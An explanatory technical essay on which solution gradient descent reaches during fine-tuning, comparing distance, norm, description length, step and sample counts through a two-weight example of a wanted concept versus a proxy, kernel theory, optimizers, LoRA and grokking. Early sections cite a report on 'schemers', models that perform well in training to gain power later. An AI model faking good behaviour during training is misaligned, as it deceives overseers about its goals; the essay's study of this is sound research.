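# Competing measures of how cheap a learned solution is for gradient descent

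## What it could mean for a solution to be cheapest

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. A network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights; a large language model has billions. The loss is a number that is high when the network's outputs are far from what the trainer wants and low when they are close. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Each step subtracts from every weight its entry in the gradient multiplied by a small number, the learning rate. After enough steps, the loss usually comes down. In practice, engineers use variants such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few random examples at a time, and Adam, the usual choice for language models, which also rescales the step separately for each weight.

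Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the network learns from broad data, typically by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. By the end, it represents many features, which are quantities that can be computed from the input and used for prediction, such as whether a sentence is in French or whether a review is hostile. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and trains further on a narrower signal. In supervised fine-tuning, the signal is a set of example answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the network produces outputs, a grader (a person, a program or another network) gives each one a reward, and the gradient steps make highly rewarded outputs more probable.

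Neither kind of signal fully determines the weights. Most networks have far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) points out that this holds even for data with random labels, and that the optimizer and the starting weights then strongly influence which setting training reaches. A setting that fits the training signal is a solution. Solutions agree on the training data but can differ everywhere else, so it matters which one training finds. In an example from *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, a model is rewarded for getting gold coins and never sees a gold round thing that isn't a coin. The goals "get gold coins" and "get gold round things" earn the same reward in training,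 but they lead to different behaviour once a gold button appears. A feature like gold-and-round, which agrees with the wanted concept on the training data and differs from it elsewhere, is a proxy.

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to end at some solutions rather than others that fit just as well. People often describe it by saying that gradient descent finds the "cheapest" solution. To make this precise, researchers look for a function of the weights such that training always ends at the solution where the function is smallest. That function then measures how cheap a solution is. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reviews the results so far. For linear regression, the function exists. For a single ReLU neuron (a unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative) trained on squared error from a start at zero, it provably doesn't, because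 any function that gave the right answer for every data set would have to be constant over all nonzero weights and so couldn't rank solutions. An approximate version still holds, in which the solution found is never more than twice as large as the smallest one. Since the exact claim fails for one neuron, a claim about a whole language model will be approximate at best.

### Five measures

The looser usage has a different problem, which is that the price could be any of at least five things.

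- Parameter distance is how far the weights move from their pretrained values, under a stated norm (a rule for turning many separate changes into one length, most often the Euclidean one: square the changes, add them up, take the root).
- Weight norm is how large the final weights are, measured from zero.
- Description length is the number of bits it takes to specify a solution in a stated code; it is conditional when the code gets the pretrained model for free.
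- Step count is the number of gradient updates it takes to reach a solution, for a stated optimizer and learning rate.
- Sample count is the number of training examples it takes before training learns a solution, or comes to prefer it to its rivals.

Weight norm and description length can be calculated from the final weights, though description length also requires a choice of code. Parameter distance depends on the starting weights as well, but not on the path between the two, so a run that moves far away and then returns counts as close. Step count depends on the path. Sample count depends on what the data contain that could distinguish one solution from another. A solution can be a dozen steps away and still need thousands of examples before the loss favours it.

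*Scheming AIs* makes a similar distinction among the arguments for expecting "schemers", models that perform well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. Some of these arguments concern the path that SGD has to take, and others concern the final properties of the model. The terms are still ambiguous, though. One argument depends on which modification to a model is easiest for SGD to make. An accompanying analogy with human evolution refers to the "smallest" modification to existing values, then corrects this in parentheses to the "easiest" one. "Smallest" describes a distance, but "easiest" could describe a distance, a number of steps, or perhaps the chance that the search happens to find the change at all.

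The ambiguity is understandable because the measures agree in simple cases. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on strings of binary inputs to report the value of one particular input and whether the sum of four others was odd. They note that the second feature is harder by several overlapping measures, including the size of the smallest network that can compute it and the number of updates and amount of data needed to learn it. The choice of measure therefore hardly matters for this pair, but the measures may disagree about two features that a pretrained network already has.

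Researchers who study generalization, or how well networks do on new data, have treated these measures as distinct for years. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 image classifiers and scored each on about 40 measures, including distance from the initial weights, several norms of the final weights and the speed of optimization. Speed was somewhat predictive of the gap between training and test performance, while many of the norms correlated with that gap in the wrong direction. Predicting the gap is related to the question here but separate from it, because a measure may be useless for predicting test error and still correctly describe which solution training reaches.

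The optimizer complicates both questions. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained the same image network on the same pictures of clothing and changed one setting at a time. When the training set was small, switching from SGD with momentum to Adam at the same learning rate reduced one popular norm from around 100,000 to around 0.1, but barely changed the test error. The size of the weights at the end of training therefore depends partly on the optimizer, and a statement that training "prefers small weights" is incomplete unless it specifies the optimizer.

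### Two claims about reuse

Reuse means fitting the new signal by connecting behaviour to a feature learned in pretraining instead of building a new one. "Reuse is cheapest" can mean that using an existing feature is cheaper than building a new one, or that the wanted concept is cheaper to use than the network's other existing features. These claims need separate support. In the coin example, a network pretrained on much of the internet surely represents both coins and gold round things. If old features are cheaper than new ones, that would explain why fine-tuning doesn't invent a third feature, but not whether the model ends up pursuing coins or gold round things.

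Theory supports the claim that gradient descent favours reusing old features over learning new ones. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a simple network in which each input coordinate is a feature whose coefficient is the product of two weights, and derives the penalty that training implicitly minimizes. A coordinate that was active after pretraining adds nothing to this penalty as long as its coefficient keeps its sign, whereas a new coordinate adds the usual amount, proportional to the size of its coefficient. Reusing features also reduces the number of samples needed. With clean data and a good starting point, only the coordinates missing from the pretrained model require the extra samples needed to search through all the possible ones.

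That same result also shows why the claim about the wanted concept doesn't follow automatically. The zero penalty applies to every coordinate that pretraining switched on, useful or not, provided its sign stays the same, so an inherited proxy is favored as much as an inherited concept. When the pretrained model includes irrelevant coordinates, Declèves and colleagues prove only a weaker guarantee, that fine-tuning recovers all the right coordinates but may keep some of the wrong ones it inherited.

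Fine-tuning doesn't always favor pretrained features over new ones. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) study a closely related model and find four regimes, depending on the scale of the weights in different layers. In two of them, the solution that fine-tuning selects doesn't depend on pretraining. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) prove that fine-tuning can add one new feature while keeping all the pretrained ones, using a number of examples that grows only with the dimension of the input. Their proof assumes that the output weights adjust infinitely faster than the hidden ones.

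The competition between the wanted concept and its rivals depends a lot on how strongly the network represents each. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks that had learned an easy feature and a hard one perfectly still represented them very unequally, with the easy feature accounting for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Across their wider experiments, features that were simpler or learned earlier tended to account for more of the variation, although some combinations of architecture, optimizer and task weakened or reversed the pattern. Proxies are often simpler than the concepts they stand in for, so it is reasonable to consider a case where the network represents the proxy more strongly. The smallest such case has two weights.

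### A network with two weights

Suppose a pretrained network already has a feature for the wanted concept, C, and one for a proxy, P. On the training example, C has activation 1 and P has activation 3. Fine-tuning adjusts only w_C and w_P, the weights that connect these features to the output. The output is w_C + 3w_P, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error.

Infinitely many pairs satisfy w_C + 3w_P = 1, and each is a solution. The pair (1, 0) uses C alone, (0, 1/3) uses P alone, and all the others use both. These mixtures differ in how much each feature contributes to the output, which is w_C for C and 3w_P for P. Each contribution is also what the network would output if the other feature were inactive, so the contributions show how the network will behave on inputs where only one feature is active. Both features already exist, so the example tests only whether the wanted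 concept beats its rival, not whether old features beat new ones.

Suppose pretraining left the weights (w_C, w_P) at (1, −1). The output is then −2 and the error is −3. The gradient is the error times the two activations, (−3, −9), so with a learning rate of 0.05 the first step adds 0.15 to w_C and 0.45 to w_P. This brings the weights to (1.15, −0.55) and the output to −0.5, which halves the error. The next step halves it again. The activations never change, so every step points along (1, 3), and the weights move in a straight line towards the line of solutions, which they meet at (1.3, −0.1). There C contributes 1.3 to the output and P contributes −0.3, so the fine-tuned network relies on C.

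The direction (1, 3) is perpendicular to the line of solutions, so the nearest solution to the start is (1.3, −0.1), at a Euclidean distance of about 0.95. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general theorem for linear models and uses toy problems of the same size. Which weight changed most is a poor guide to which feature the network ends up using. Training moved P's weight by 0.9 and C's by only 0.3, but the result still relies on C because the weight was on C to begin with.

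The smallest-norm solution is (0.1, 0.3), with a length of about 0.32, compared with 1.30 for the solution that gradient descent found. Here P supplies 0.9 of the output and C supplies 0.1. A unit of weight on P produces three times as much output as a unit on C, so keeping the norm small means putting most of the weight on P. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all the weights a little at each step, pulls in this direction. But this solution is about 1.58 away from (1, −1), and plain gradient descent starting there never goes near it.

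If gradient descent starts at (0, 0) instead, the two measures agree. It moves along (1, 3) to (0.1, 0.3), and the distance it moves equals the norm of the final weights. As Declèves and colleagues observe, much of the theory of implicit bias assumes small and uninformative starting weights, and under that assumption a result about distance looks just like a result about norm. Fine-tuning starts a long way from zero, where the two differ.

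Engineers rarely use plain gradient descent on language models, so this version of the example uses sign descent, which is closer to Adam. Sign descent moves every weight by the same fixed amount in whichever direction lowers the loss, regardless of the gradient's size. Starting from (1, −1), fifteen steps of 0.05 add 0.75 to each weight and end at (1.75, −0.25), where C contributes 1.75 and P contributes −0.75. This endpoint is about 1.06 from the start in Euclidean distance, farther than (1.3, −0.1). It is the nearest solution only if distance means the largest change in any single weight.

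Sign descent is a fair but simplified stand-in for Adam, so the numbers above are only a rough guide to how Adam behaves. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, note that Adam turns into sign descent exactly when its running averages and a small stabilizing constant are all set to zero. They trained more than 1,300 language models to compare Adam with its simpler relatives. On perplexity, a score for predicting text where lower is better, Adam reached 21.9, SGD 53.6, and plain sign descent 36.8. Adding momentum, which averages recent gradients before the sign is taken, brought sign descent to 23.2. That is 96% of the way from SGD to Adam, though Adam could match it with three quarters of the training budget. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) also concludes that Adam behaves more like sign descent than like natural gradient descent, a method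 that adjusts its steps to the geometry of the model.

To compare step counts, we train one weight and freeze the other. Each step multiplies the error by 1 minus the learning rate times the square of the activation. At a learning rate of 0.05, that factor is 0.95 for C and 0.55 for P, so cutting the error to 1% of its starting value takes about 90 steps for C and 8 for P. A threefold difference in activation therefore produces an elevenfold difference in speed. But the gap depends on the learning rate. At 0.2, both take 21 steps, because the updates to w_P overshoot the target and land on alternate sides of it.

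The figure of 8 steps for P measures how quickly w_P moves, but whether the network relies on P depends on where both weights end up. From (0, 0), training w_P alone leads to (0, 1/3), where the network uses P. From (1, −1), the same 8 steps lead towards (1, 0), where the network relies wholly on C, because the steps only remove P's negative contribution.

C and P tie on description length. If the code treats the pretrained network as a list of 1,024 features, picking out any one of them takes 10 bits, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. A feature that isn't on the list would need its own description, quite possibly a long one, so this measure can rank existing features ahead of new ones, but it ranks all the existing ones equally. To break the tie, somebody has to argue that the wanted concept can be picked out in fewer bits than its rivals.

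Sample count depends on how often the two features disagree. If they disagree on 1% of inputs, the chance that n random examples contain no disagreement is 0.99 to the power of n. This first drops below 5% at n = 299, so about 299 examples give a 95% chance of at least one disagreement. Without one, the data contain no evidence for C over P, however long training runs. Suppose the disagreement is an input on which C has activation 1, P has activation 0 and the target is 1. Then w_C has to be 1, which forces w_P to be 0. Because the model has only these two weights, every optimizer that fits both examples reaches the same solution. A real network has millions of spare weights and may be able to fit one odd example separately, so 299 is closer to the number of examples needed to get any evidence for C over P than to the number needed to determine which one the network learns.

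Evidence can also break the tie in description length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits for the model plus the bits for the labels that the model fails to predict. The label bits grow with the number of examples, so more data can change which feature has the shortest total. C and P each take 10 bits, so the errors that P makes where the two disagree would give C the shorter total.

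The table collects the results. Where it gives a pair of numbers, the pair is (w_C, w_P).

| Measure | What it describes | Result in the example | Feature favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter distance from (1, −1), Euclidean | End point, given the start | (1.3, −0.1) is nearest | C |
| Parameter distance from (1, −1), largest single change | End point, given the start | (1.75, −0.25) is nearest | C |
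| Parameter distance from (0, 0), Euclidean | End point, given the start | (0.1, 0.3) is nearest | Mostly P |
| Weight norm, Euclidean | End point | (0.1, 0.3) is smallest | Mostly P |
| Description length, list of 1,024 features | End point | 10 bits each | Tie |
| Step count, one weight at a time, learning rate 0.05 | Route | About 90 steps for C, 8 for P | P, if training starts at (0, 0) |
| Sample count, 1% disagreement | Evidence | About 299 examples for a 95% chance of one disagreement | Neither before a disagreement, C after it |

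## Distance from the starting weights

In the example with two weights, plain gradient descent ended at the solution nearest its start. The same is true of any linear model trained on squared error, provided that training reaches a solution. Gunasekar and colleagues give a short argument for this. Let w be the list of weights, w₀ its starting value, and x₁ to x_N the training inputs, with more weights than examples.

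1. For each example, the gradient is a multiple of the input. Every update is therefore a sum of multiples of the training inputs, which mathematicians call lying in their span. The total movement w − w₀ is just the updates added together, so it lies in the span too. Any part of w₀ that is perpendicular to all the training inputs never changes.
2. Say training ends at the solution w*, and let w′ be any other solution. Both give the same output on every training input, so the difference w′ − w* is perpendicular to every training input.
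3. The movement w* − w₀ lies in the span and w′ − w* is perpendicular to it. They form the short sides of a right-angled triangle whose long side is w′ − w₀. By Pythagoras, w′ is farther from the start than w*.

The learning rate and the choice of examples in each batch never enter the argument, so it covers SGD as well.

### When a network behaves like a linear model

A deep network isn't linear in its weights, but a smooth function looks linear from close up. Write θ for all the network's weights, θ₀ for their pretrained values and f(x; θ) for the output on input x. The first-order expansion around the pretrained weights is

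f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. The only unknown on the right-hand side is the movement θ − θ₀, so this is a linear model whose inputs are the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀). If the expansion stays accurate throughout training, the theorem applies, and gradient descent on squared error ends at the solution nearest the pretrained weights.

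The neural tangent kernel, ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. If it is zero between x and every training input, fine-tuning does not change the pretrained model's output on x.

Training is in the kernel regime when the expansion holds and these gradients stay nearly fixed. The idea comes from the theory of infinitely wide networks with random starting weights. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that the width, the learning rate and the scale of the starting weights together determine whether a network stays in this regime, and that practical networks are often far from it.

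A pretrained network is neither infinitely wide nor random, so it was unclear whether the theory applied to fine-tuning. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, using 14 classification tasks and 16 or 64 examples per class. Eight of the tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour, but the thresholds were generous because the linear approximation only had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning. With 16 examples per class, a classifier built from the kernel scored 88.3% on a sentiment task, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning with SGD. On a task of sorting questions by type, it scored 56.0%, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning.

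Malladi and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the prompt. For sentiment, they had the model fill in a blank with a word like "great" or "terrible", which is close to what it did in pretraining. For the question task, the prompt was a single colon. Similarly, in their theorem, a wide enough pretrained network that already nearly solves the prompted task has small errors, so its weights hardly need to move and its gradients stay nearly the same.

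Tests on larger models are more recent. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tracked the kernel of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. The kernel changed in size but kept nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity to the initial kernel above 0.99 (1 would mean identical up to scale). This is good evidence for the kernel picture, but under the paper's own bound, a cosine of 0.99 still allows the training dynamics to deviate from the fixed-kernel version by about 14% at any moment.

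In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with an added penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights. On a sentiment task, ordinary fine-tuning ended 2.52 from the start with 91.6% accuracy, while fine-tuning with a fairly strong penalty ended 0.34 from the start with 91.2%. The ordinary run went about seven times as far for nearly the same accuracy. This suggests that distance is a poor description of what unpenalized fine-tuning minimizes in practice. It isn't quite a counterexample to the theorem, because equal test accuracy doesn't mean an equal fit to the training data, and the optimizer was a variant of Adam. The penalty also didn't reliably make the network more linear. The gap between the network and its linear approximation was 2.79 without a penalty, 3.40 with a weak one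 and 1.71 with the strongest.

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's path over a run of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. The lines explained around 80% of the variation for a typical weight, compared with around 40% in supervised fine-tuning. This linearity in time is easy to confuse with the kernel regime, which requires the network's output to be linear in its weights, but a network can have either property without the other.

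### Which features the nearest solution uses

Suppose two features rise and fall together on the training data, and each acts on the output through its own group of weights. Gradient descent moves each group in proportion to the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. The resulting change in output is that movement multiplied by the same gradient, so each feature's share of the change is proportional to the square of its gradient's size. In the two-weight example, P's activation was three times C's, so P produced nine times as much of the change.

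The distance measure therefore supports a bias towards features with large gradients at the start. A feature can have a large gradient because the network represents it strongly or because later layers already amplify it. The wanted concept may have neither advantage. If the network represents a proxy more strongly than the wanted concept, as Lampinen and colleagues' results on easy features suggest, the nearest solution changes the proxy's contribution more.

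The starting point can outweigh this. Training doesn't change the part of the weights that is perpendicular to the training gradients, so a pretrained network that relied heavily on the concept may still do so afterwards.

The kernel regime also can't be used to show that networks prefer old features to new ones, because it assumes that the features stay nearly fixed. Evidence that a run was in the kernel regime is evidence that the run reused features, but it doesn't identify which ones.

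### Nearest according to which optimizer

Euclidean distance suits gradient descent because each step goes directly against the gradient, the direction that lowers the loss most among very small steps of a given Euclidean length. If length instead means the largest change in any single weight, the best step is a sign descent step. If it means the sum of the absolute changes, the best step moves only the weight with the largest gradient.

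Gunasekar and colleagues show that these methods, known collectively as steepest descent, end at the nearest solution under their own norm when that norm is Euclidean or a weighted version of it, but not always for other norms. In one case with three weights and two training examples, steepest descent under another norm ended at different solutions for different learning rates, and it missed the nearest one even with infinitesimal steps. Sign descent found its nearest solution in the two-weight example because a single training example keeps the signs the same at every step. With several examples, the signs can change partway through.

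The theorems for classification are cleaner, but they describe the final direction of the weights rather than a final set of weights. Language models and classifiers usually train on a logarithmic loss, which keeps falling as the correct answer's score rises. If a linear model can classify all the training data correctly, training makes its weights grow forever while their direction converges. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that, for a loss of this type, steepest descent under any norm converges to the maximum-margin direction, which gives the worst-scoring training example the highest score possible for weights of a fixed norm.

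The starting weights don't appear in that result, but distance from them can remain relevant for much longer than a short fine-tuning run lasts. Under gradient descent, the weights grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each tenfold increase in training adds roughly the same amount.

With that caveat, the theorems show that the optimizer matters. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) finds that Adam maximizes the margin under the max-norm (the size of the largest weight), while gradient descent maximizes it under the Euclidean norm. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends this to a class of nonlinear networks, assuming that the learning rate decays and the direction of the weights converges. In that setting, Adam approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the best margin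 but may not have the best margin overall. The solution can also depend on batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam reaches the Euclidean solution instead when it processes one example at a time.

Muon, a newer optimizer for language models, updates each weight matrix as a unit. A matrix stretches different directions by different amounts, called its singular values. In its idealized form, Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of an update to 1, so weak directions move as much as strong ones. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) showed that this version maximizes the margin under the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value.

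In practice, Muon approximates this operation with a few rounds of matrix multiplication and adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that with these two changes, Muon ends up at the same solution as gradient descent on linear classification. Late in training the gradient becomes much smaller than the constant, so dividing by their sum is nearly the same as dividing by a fixed number, and Muon's steps turn into ordinary gradient steps. The default constant is 0.0000001, and for the logistic loss the proof also requires a learning rate no larger than a multiple of it. A real fine-tuning run will probably stop well before this happens. A limit that depends on such a detail seems unlikely to settle which solutions Muon favors over a few thousand steps.

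For fine-tuning, it is more useful to compare the methods over a short run. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, so a feature's share of the change in output is proportional to its gradient rather than to the gradient squared, as it is in gradient descent. In the two-weight example, this reduces P's advantage over C from ninefold to threefold. An optimizer like Adam may therefore favour strongly represented features less than the theorem for gradient descent implies, though it would still favour them.

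### The same function at a different distance

Even with the norm and optimizer fixed, networks that compute the same function can be at different distances from the starting weights. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by c and dividing the next layer's weights by c therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged. For example, if a unit has no bias, changing its incoming weight from 1 to 10 and its outgoing weight from 1 to 0.1 moves the pair a Euclidean distance of about 9.0 without changing the function.

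The rescaling affects what training does next, even though it leaves the network's behavior before fine-tuning unchanged on every input. Suppose a network has one such unit for C and one for P, each with weights (1, 1), and both receive an input of 1 on the training example. The output gradient for each unit is (1, 1), with a squared length of 2, so C and P contribute equally to the change in output. If C's unit is rescaled to (10, 0.1), its gradient becomes (0.1, 10), with a squared length of 100.01. In the linear approximation, C then accounts for about 98% of the change. Rescaling P's unit instead would make P account for 98%.

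Anguita and colleagues found a similar effect in their simpler model, where the relative scale of the layers doesn't affect which function pretraining finds but does affect fine-tuning. So an argument that the wanted concept is "closer" than its rivals needs a claim about how pretraining happened to spread the size of the weights across layers, in addition to claims about what the pretrained model has learned or how it behaves.

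### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

By most measurements, fine-tuning does not move a model very far from its starting weights. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020) found that fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early language model, were much closer to the pretrained weights than two random starting points are to each other. The distance increased with the number of training steps, which is one reason distance and step count are hard to separate in practice. In two pairs of somewhat newer models, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) measured a distance of at most 8% of the norm of the pretrained weights.

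Reinforcement learning can move the weights even less. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a relative change of about 0.1% in the main layers of a 14-billion-weight model after 200 steps. No single weight moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix.

These small numbers have to be measured carefully because many models store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that rounds away very small changes. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found that 77–98% of the weights never changed in early runs that stored weights in bf16. With 32-bit storage, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same. This is a reason to be cautious about the report in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) that 68.5–96.0% of weights don't change.

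Fine-tuning doesn't always keep the weights close to their starting values, either, and the claim that it barely moves them applies only to short fine-tuning. Altaf compared released models with their pretrained versions. For ordinary instruction-tuned models, the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was at least 0.99. For specialist maths and coding models, which had trained on far more data, it was between 0.20 and 0.60.

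A small distance also doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. In one of Altaf's tests, a random update of the same size as a real one cut a model's accuracy on school maths problems from 60% to 5%. The effect of an update therefore depends heavily on its direction, which distance doesn't measure. Real updates are far from random. In one small model, the strongest direction of the update accounted for 4.2% of its squared length on average, against 0.6% for random noise, although many weaker directions together still accounted for most of the squared length.

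### What low-rank adapters restrict

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to selected matrices. A pretrained matrix W₀ becomes W₀ + (α/r)BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a fixed scale. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged.

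LoRA restricts the update to at most r independent directions but doesn't limit how far the weights move. The LoRA run in *What Broke & Why* moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning, but it used a larger model and half as many steps, so the comparison is weak evidence about LoRA itself. As in a ReLU network, rescaling also makes distance ambiguous, since doubling LoRA's B matrix and halving its A matrix leaves their product unchanged.

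With so few directions available, LoRA may have to make large changes in new ones. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the strongest directions of the weight matrices before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to existing directions. LoRA added "intruder dimensions", strong new directions that resembled none of the old ones. In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but not at rank 2,048 when the task was maths. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) calculates how strong an update has to be before an intruder appears, and finds that real adapters produce them 1.2 to 1.5 times earlier than predicted.

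This is consistent with a theorem of Malladi and colleagues that, in the kernel regime, LoRA with a large enough r leaves the kernel almost unchanged and so trains much like full fine-tuning. The theorem is about outputs, whereas intruder dimensions are a property of the weights, and two updates can agree on every training input and still differ in length and direction. Equal scores therefore don't show that a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned one reached the same solution, or that either reached the one nearest the starting weights.

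## Size of the weights

As training continues under the logistic loss used for classification, the starting weights matter less, and the norm of the weights, measured from zero, becomes the quantity that describes which solution training approaches.

### Why a large margin means a small norm

A two-class classifier can sort inputs into classes labelled +1 and −1 by the sign of its output. An example's margin is the output times the correct label, which is positive when the classifier gets the example right. The margin of a data set is the smallest margin of any example in it.

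Doubling every weight of a linear classifier doubles the margin without changing any decisions, so comparing margins only makes sense at a fixed norm. Suppose weights of norm 1 give a margin of 0.5 in direction A and 0.25 in direction B. The weights then need a norm of 2 in direction A and 4 in direction B to reach a margin of 1. The direction with the largest margin at a fixed norm is therefore also the one with the smallest norm at a fixed margin.

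Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to this direction. Gunasekar and colleagues later extended the result to other norms. The loss on an example shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so late in training almost all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins. Each step adds multiples of those examples to the weights, and the starting values' share of the total shrinks toward zero.

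A "small norm" here means small relative to the margin, even though the weights grow during training. In an image classifier that Soudry and colleagues trained, the norm rose from 13.6 after 50 passes through the data to 27.5 after 4,000, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

The proxy P's share of the output approaches its limit extremely slowly. If the two-weight example used a logistic loss and started from (1, −1), P would contribute as much as the wanted concept C after about 50 steps and supply 70% of the output after about 820. It would take about 325,000 steps to reach 80%, and the limit is 90%.

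Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the result to networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c to the power L. A ReLU network without bias terms is one example, with L equal to its number of layers. They divide the margin by the norm to the power L and prove that a smoothed version of this ratio never falls once the training loss is low enough. The direction of the weights then tends towards points that satisfy the first-order conditions for the smallest norm at a fixed margin. As in Gronich and Vardi's result for Adam, training can still settle on a solution that isn't the best overall, which here means one with a larger norm than necessary. The theorem doesn't cover standard transformers, because attention exponentiates its scores, so multiplying the weights by c doesn't multiply the output by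 a fixed power of c.

### Grokking and circuit efficiency

The small-norm solution may or may not be the one the trainer wants. This question arises most clearly in grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, does badly on test data for a long time, and then suddenly does well on the test data too.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied small transformers that learn to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible questions. In one run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, but the test loss only started to fall around step 3,500.

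Their explanation involves two circuits, or internal mechanisms, one that memorizes the training answers and one that computes the sum by a general rule. Larger outputs lower the training loss, but larger weights raise the weight decay penalty. Moving norm from a circuit that produces little output per unit of norm to a more efficient one therefore lowers the total. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorizes first and switches to the general rule later.

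Memorizing becomes less efficient as the data set grows. Each extra example increases the norm that the memorizing circuit needs for a given output, but not the norm that the general rule needs. Varma and colleagues confirmed both effects by measuring networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, and networks that had almost entirely adopted the rule. There should therefore be a critical data set size below which memorizing is more efficient than the rule. The strength of the weight decay shouldn't affect this size, because it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient.

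To test the prediction, they trained networks on the full table until test accuracy reached 100%, then continued training on only a small part of it. If that part was below a critical size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they called "ungrokking". The critical size was almost the same for every strength of weight decay. They also looked for networks whose test accuracy stops rising partway, with the two circuits evenly matched. At least 6 of 200 runs near the critical size clearly showed this.

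Ungrokking is a small-scale example of fine-tuning, and it counts against a simple version of the reuse argument. The network already had a perfect rule that fit every example in the smaller set, but it lost that rule during further training. Gradient descent favors a low-norm solution whether or not the network already has it.

Starting with the rule still helped. Networks that did so reached about 70% test accuracy with 800–1,000 training examples, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification, since the initial weights and the path training takes affect which circuits it finds.

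The argument is also less informative about a wanted concept and a proxy than about a rule and a list of answers. As long as the proxy agrees with the concept on all the training data, neither requires any memorizing, so more data doesn't make the proxy less efficient. Once they disagree, a network that uses the proxy has to memorize the exceptions. If those are 1% of the data, the critical size could be very large. Below that size, weight decay favours whichever feature gives more output per unit of weight, which was the proxy in the two-weight example.

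### Early and late solutions

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that the measure that describes training can change partway through a run. The proof covers the same kind of scalable network, trained with a small weight decay λ from starting weights multiplied by a large number α.

1. While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction changes the output a lot. The network can fit the data without leaving the kernel regime, so it finds the solution that a linear model would.
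2. Weight decay shrinks the weights roughly as αe^(−λt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps, and leaves their direction almost unchanged.
3. At about t = (log α)/λ, the weights are no longer large. The linear approximation breaks down, and training soon reaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for a small norm.

The change is sharp. In one test, a network had to fill in a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. It fitted those entries in about 10 steps but took about a million to get the rest right.

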